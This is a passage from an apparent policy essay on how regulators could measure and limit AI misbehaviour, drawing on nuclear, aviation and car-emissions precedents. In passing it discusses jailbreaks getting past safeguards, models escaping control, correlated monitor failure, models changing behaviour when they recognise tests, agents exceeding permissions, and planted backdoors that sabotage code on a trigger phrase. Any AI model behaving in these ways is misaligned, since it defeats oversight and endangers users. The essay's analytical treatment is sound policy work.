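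Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in that last group. They argue that regulators work by generalising, so they need a fairly stable class of products that cause similar problems for reasons they understand. AI tools differ in design, training data and use, and developers keep changing them. The harms are just as varied, so no single performance test could cover them all. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, social media feeds that showed a girl material about self-harm before she took her own life, and software for sorting job applicants that favoured men.

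Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they are meant to prevent. A ban on using race as a variable may not stop a model from discriminating, because the model can learn to do so from postcodes. Under a management-based rule, the developer would have to look for such effects, correct them and keep looking. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside audit might have led the self-driving car's developer to test more at night, when the fatal crash happened.

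They accept performance tests for narrow uses. If AI helps to operate a car's brakes, the car can take the same braking test as any other. They also accept specific rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves. But they object to uniform tests for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything.

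This argument is persuasive against a single test for "AI" but weaker against a test for one kind of misbehaviour. Drivers also use cars in many ways, and regulators handled this variety by choosing a representative drive and measuring a few pollutants. A rule about agents that exceed their permissions would not need to cover biased hiring software.

Frontier developers also differ less than the argument implies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Most of these train similar kinds of model in similar ways, and they differ less than a slaughterhouse and a sausage factory do. By Coglianese and Lazer's rule, regulators who can't measure the harm could still require particular safeguards if the firms are alike, such as a monitor on every agent that can run commands. But such a requirement could be out of date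 within a year.

Evidence from other fields suggests that management-based rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan how to reduce it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food plants had to adopt safety plans. But researchers could show this only because they could measure emissions and count illnesses. Researchers have no comparable measure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a regulator could enforce safety plans for years without learning whether the plans had reduced that risk.

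### Limits stated as a probability

Regulators in some industries use numbers even for disasters that almost never happen. The American nuclear regulator's safety goals, adopted in 1986, start from a judgement about fairness, which is that living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the added risk should be no more than about 1 in 2 million a year.

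Nobody can measure a risk that small directly. Regulators use a more practical benchmark of no more than one case of serious damage to a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers estimate whether a plant meets it by breaking an accident into steps. Suppose, in an invented example, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators fail to start in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, and the last backup then fails 1 time in 50. The frequency of that accident is

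1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 1 million per year

The engineers repeat this for every sequence of failures they can think of and add up the results. The total is too low if they overlook a sequence, or if one event, such as a flood, disables both the generators and the backup. As a rough check, the world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them have had severe meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the benchmark, although many of the world's reactors predate it or fell under other countries' rules.

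Aviation's best-known figure is that a failure which would destroy an airliner should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then divided that rate by 100, their estimate of how many possible failures could destroy an aircraft, which was a round number they chose rather than measured.

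The billion-hour figure works because engineers can test pumps and valves for long periods, and a new pump fails about as often as the last one of the same design. They have no equivalent evidence for software. Aviation regulators know of no sound way to estimate a failure probability for code, so instead of asking for one, they require the manufacturer to follow a strict development process, with the most checks for code whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Aviation has one of the most numerical safety regimes in the world, yet it relies on something close to management-based regulation for software, the part that most resembles AI.

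### What an AI probability would consist of

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that risk tiers for advanced AI could depend on expected harm, with each tier requiring particular safeguards. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. The EU code allows estimates in this form, and its example combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

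A 1% chance of €1 billion in damage and a 0.001% chance of €1 trillion have the same expected damage, €10 million, but most governments would worry more about the second. A single limit on expected damage would not distinguish between them, so a regulator would probably need separate limits for different sizes of disaster.

Estimating the probability is harder. An analyst could break an attack with an AI-designed weapon into steps, as nuclear engineers do with reactor accidents. The ranges in this example are invented, but they are no wider than many honest experts might give.

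| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share in which the attacker gets past the safeguards | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those in which the model's help leads to a successful attack | 0.01% | 1% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.0001 | 5 |

The answer ranges from one attack in 10,000 years to five a year. Testers could narrow the range in the second row by trying to jailbreak the model. A trial like the one with 153 novices is relevant to the third row, though that one was too small to settle it. The first row depends on how many people want to commit mass murder and would use AI to do it, which no test of a model can measure.

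No one can fill in the row for a model that escapes human control from experience. The steps leading to an escape also depend on one another more than pumps do. Thousands of copies of a model share the same faults, so a monitor built on that model may fail in the cases it is supposed to catch.

These estimates therefore rest on expert judgement, and whether a developer met a legal limit of, say, 1 in 100,000 a year would depend mostly on which experts it had hired. A stated probability can still be useful. The Oxford Martin group argues that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". If a developer has to write down 1 in 1,000, others can dispute the figure and the reasoning behind it, which is hard to do with a rating of "moderate". A legislature could use such a number to state what it wants from developers' plans, even if no inspector could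 enforce it.

Critics also object that the numbers in existing frameworks have no derivation. In December 2025, New York's law counted a disaster only if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Three months later, the threshold was more than 50. New York took the lower figure from California's definition to align the two laws, and neither statute explains its choice. A rough convention does little damage when it only determines which disasters a developer must plan for, but it would matter far more in a limit that determined whether a model could be sold. The EU code at least requires developers to justify their tiers, while the American laws require only a description.

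### Building the measurements first

Steinhardt argues in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that better measurement makes regulation possible. For example, regulators could set fuel-economy standards for cars because chassis dynamometers gave them repeatable figures. Companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging from space revealed which sites it came from. Operators now repair major leaks within days, and the EU has since adopted satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels.

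Steinhardt thinks AI regulation is held back by a lack of measuring tools. The AI Act requires evaluations with "standardized protocols and tools", but without test suites that others can run, developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. He wants people with technical skills to build those suites and make evaluation less laborious, since a single set of evaluations can now take months of skilled work. He also wants tools that would let an auditor examine a model without being able to copy it. His organisation, Transluce, builds evaluation tools, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the Act's requirement is still hard to enforce without shared tests.

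The history of car emissions only partly supports him. Fuel-economy standards did come after the test, but exhaust law and its test developed together. Congress ordered a 90% cut in exhaust emissions before engineers had finished the test that EPA would use to enforce it. Instruments also achieve little unless they are used, and for years regulators did not use portable exhaust analysers on ordinary diesel cars.

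Testing cars on dynamometers was also easier than evaluating AI, because chemists could already measure the exhaust gases. Even if a test suite for deception were inexpensive and reproducible, researchers would still have to show that its score predicted how a model behaved outside the test.

### Planning for measures to fail

Gasser and colleagues doubt that any fixed measure of AI will last, because of Goodhart's law. Replacing a failed benchmark with a harder one only helps for a while. They think that when a measure stops working, regulators should treat the failure as information about how developers are responding to oversight.

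They overstate part of their argument. They write that a model adapts while evaluators are testing it, without needing a human to plan the adaptation. A model can recognise a test and change its behaviour in response, but its parameters usually stay fixed during an evaluation, and a developer cannot train it on questions the developer has never seen. A secret test that the regulator uses once should therefore stay useful much longer than a public leaderboard.

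Their remedies are practical, though. They would use several measures and report each separately, because a combined score can rise while one of its parts gets worse. Emissions law already requires a car to meet separate limits for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, so a manufacturer can't offset too much of one with less of the other. An AI regulator could similarly pair a limit on harmful answers with a limit on refusing harmless requests.

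Each extra limit also adds a chance of failing a good product by accident. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. The regulator would have to allow for this with larger samples or a right to retest.

Gasser and colleagues would also give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it would be invalid unless reviewers confirmed that it still tracked what it was meant to track. They list warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and test results that improve while real-world outcomes do not. Evaluators with different incentives would do the checking.

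Giving a test an expiry date makes it harder to tighten a limit over time. Regulators were able to keep lowering exhaust limits for half a century because the main test changed little after 1975. If an AI regulator replaced its test every two years, a limit of 2% on the new test might be stricter or looser than 3% on the old one. The regulator could connect the two scales by running the same models through both tests, but developers would need to keep old models available, which a law could easily require.

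Gasser and colleagues disagree with Steinhardt less than they first appear to. Somebody has to build a measure before it can expire, and a suite that is easy to run is also easy to recheck. The two sides differ on what a legislature should write into law. If good measures last, the legislature can set a number and a schedule for lowering it. Otherwise, it should set the procedure for reviewing measures and leave the numbers to an agency. Nearly all the experience with AI benchmarks so far favours the second approach.

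### Requiring developers to produce the metric

A legislature could apply the technology-forcing approach of 1970 to measurement, and forbid the release of models above some level of capability until their developers had a valid way to measure misbehaviour. Developers have the money, staff and access to their own models to look for one, but at present they have little reason to seek a measure that could be used against them.

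The judges in the air-bag case wanted a sound test before a rule could force new technology. A rule that required developers to produce the test itself would need an objective way to tell a good test from a bad one, so that the regulator could decide when a developer had complied. If the rule only required "a valid metric of alignment", each developer would submit one that made its own models look good, and the regulator would again have to rely on opinion.

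A blind trial would be more objective. The regulator could have independent researchers train 20 models, some with hidden faults, such as a habit of sabotaging code when a certain phrase appears. The developer would apply its metric without knowing which models were faulty. If passing required at least 18 correct classifications, a metric no better than a coin toss would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. A metric that passed could still miss faults that arise naturally, so a pass would be necessary but not sufficient evidence.

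Prediction is a good second check because it concerns the models people use. Before release, the developer would state how many unauthorised actions its model would take per million tasks. Auditors would later count these actions in a sample of the logs. A developer that predicted 10 per million would fail if the auditors found a rate of 80, however good its documentation was. The rule would also have to penalise overestimates, or developers would predict a very high number. Carmakers made similar predictions about how a prototype's emissions would rise with wear.

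The EU code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The AI Office, which receives the frameworks containing these estimates, could compare them with what happened and publish the results, although the code does not require it to.

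Neither check works for catastrophes, since there would be no outcome to compare with the prediction. A mandate could produce a measure of common misbehaviour within a few years, but a developer could not prove with these checks that it had measured the risk of losing control of a model.

The law would also need to say what happens if developers try to produce a metric that passes and fail. Legislators might not be able to sustain a permanent ban on release, and an open-ended extension would remove the pressure to keep trying. An AI law could follow the example of EPA's interim exhaust limits of 1973 and allow a limited release until the developer had a metric that passed. For example, the developer could release the model only to vetted users, or without the ability to run commands unsupervised.

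Separate metrics from each company would be of little use for setting a common limit, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's incompatible loss figures show. Developers would have to share their methods, and competition law might hinder this, as it did carmakers' research on emission controls. The alternative is to pay someone else to develop a common metric. Hadfield's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, partly because its system of independent verification organisations would draw money and talent into "the measurement science we lack". Independent verifiers would have less reason than developers to choose a flattering measure, though they might still compete for business by being lenient.

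Legal pressure has produced a measuring instrument before. The 1998 truck-engine settlements led to the kind of portable analyser later used to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but everyone already agreed on what that instrument had to measure.
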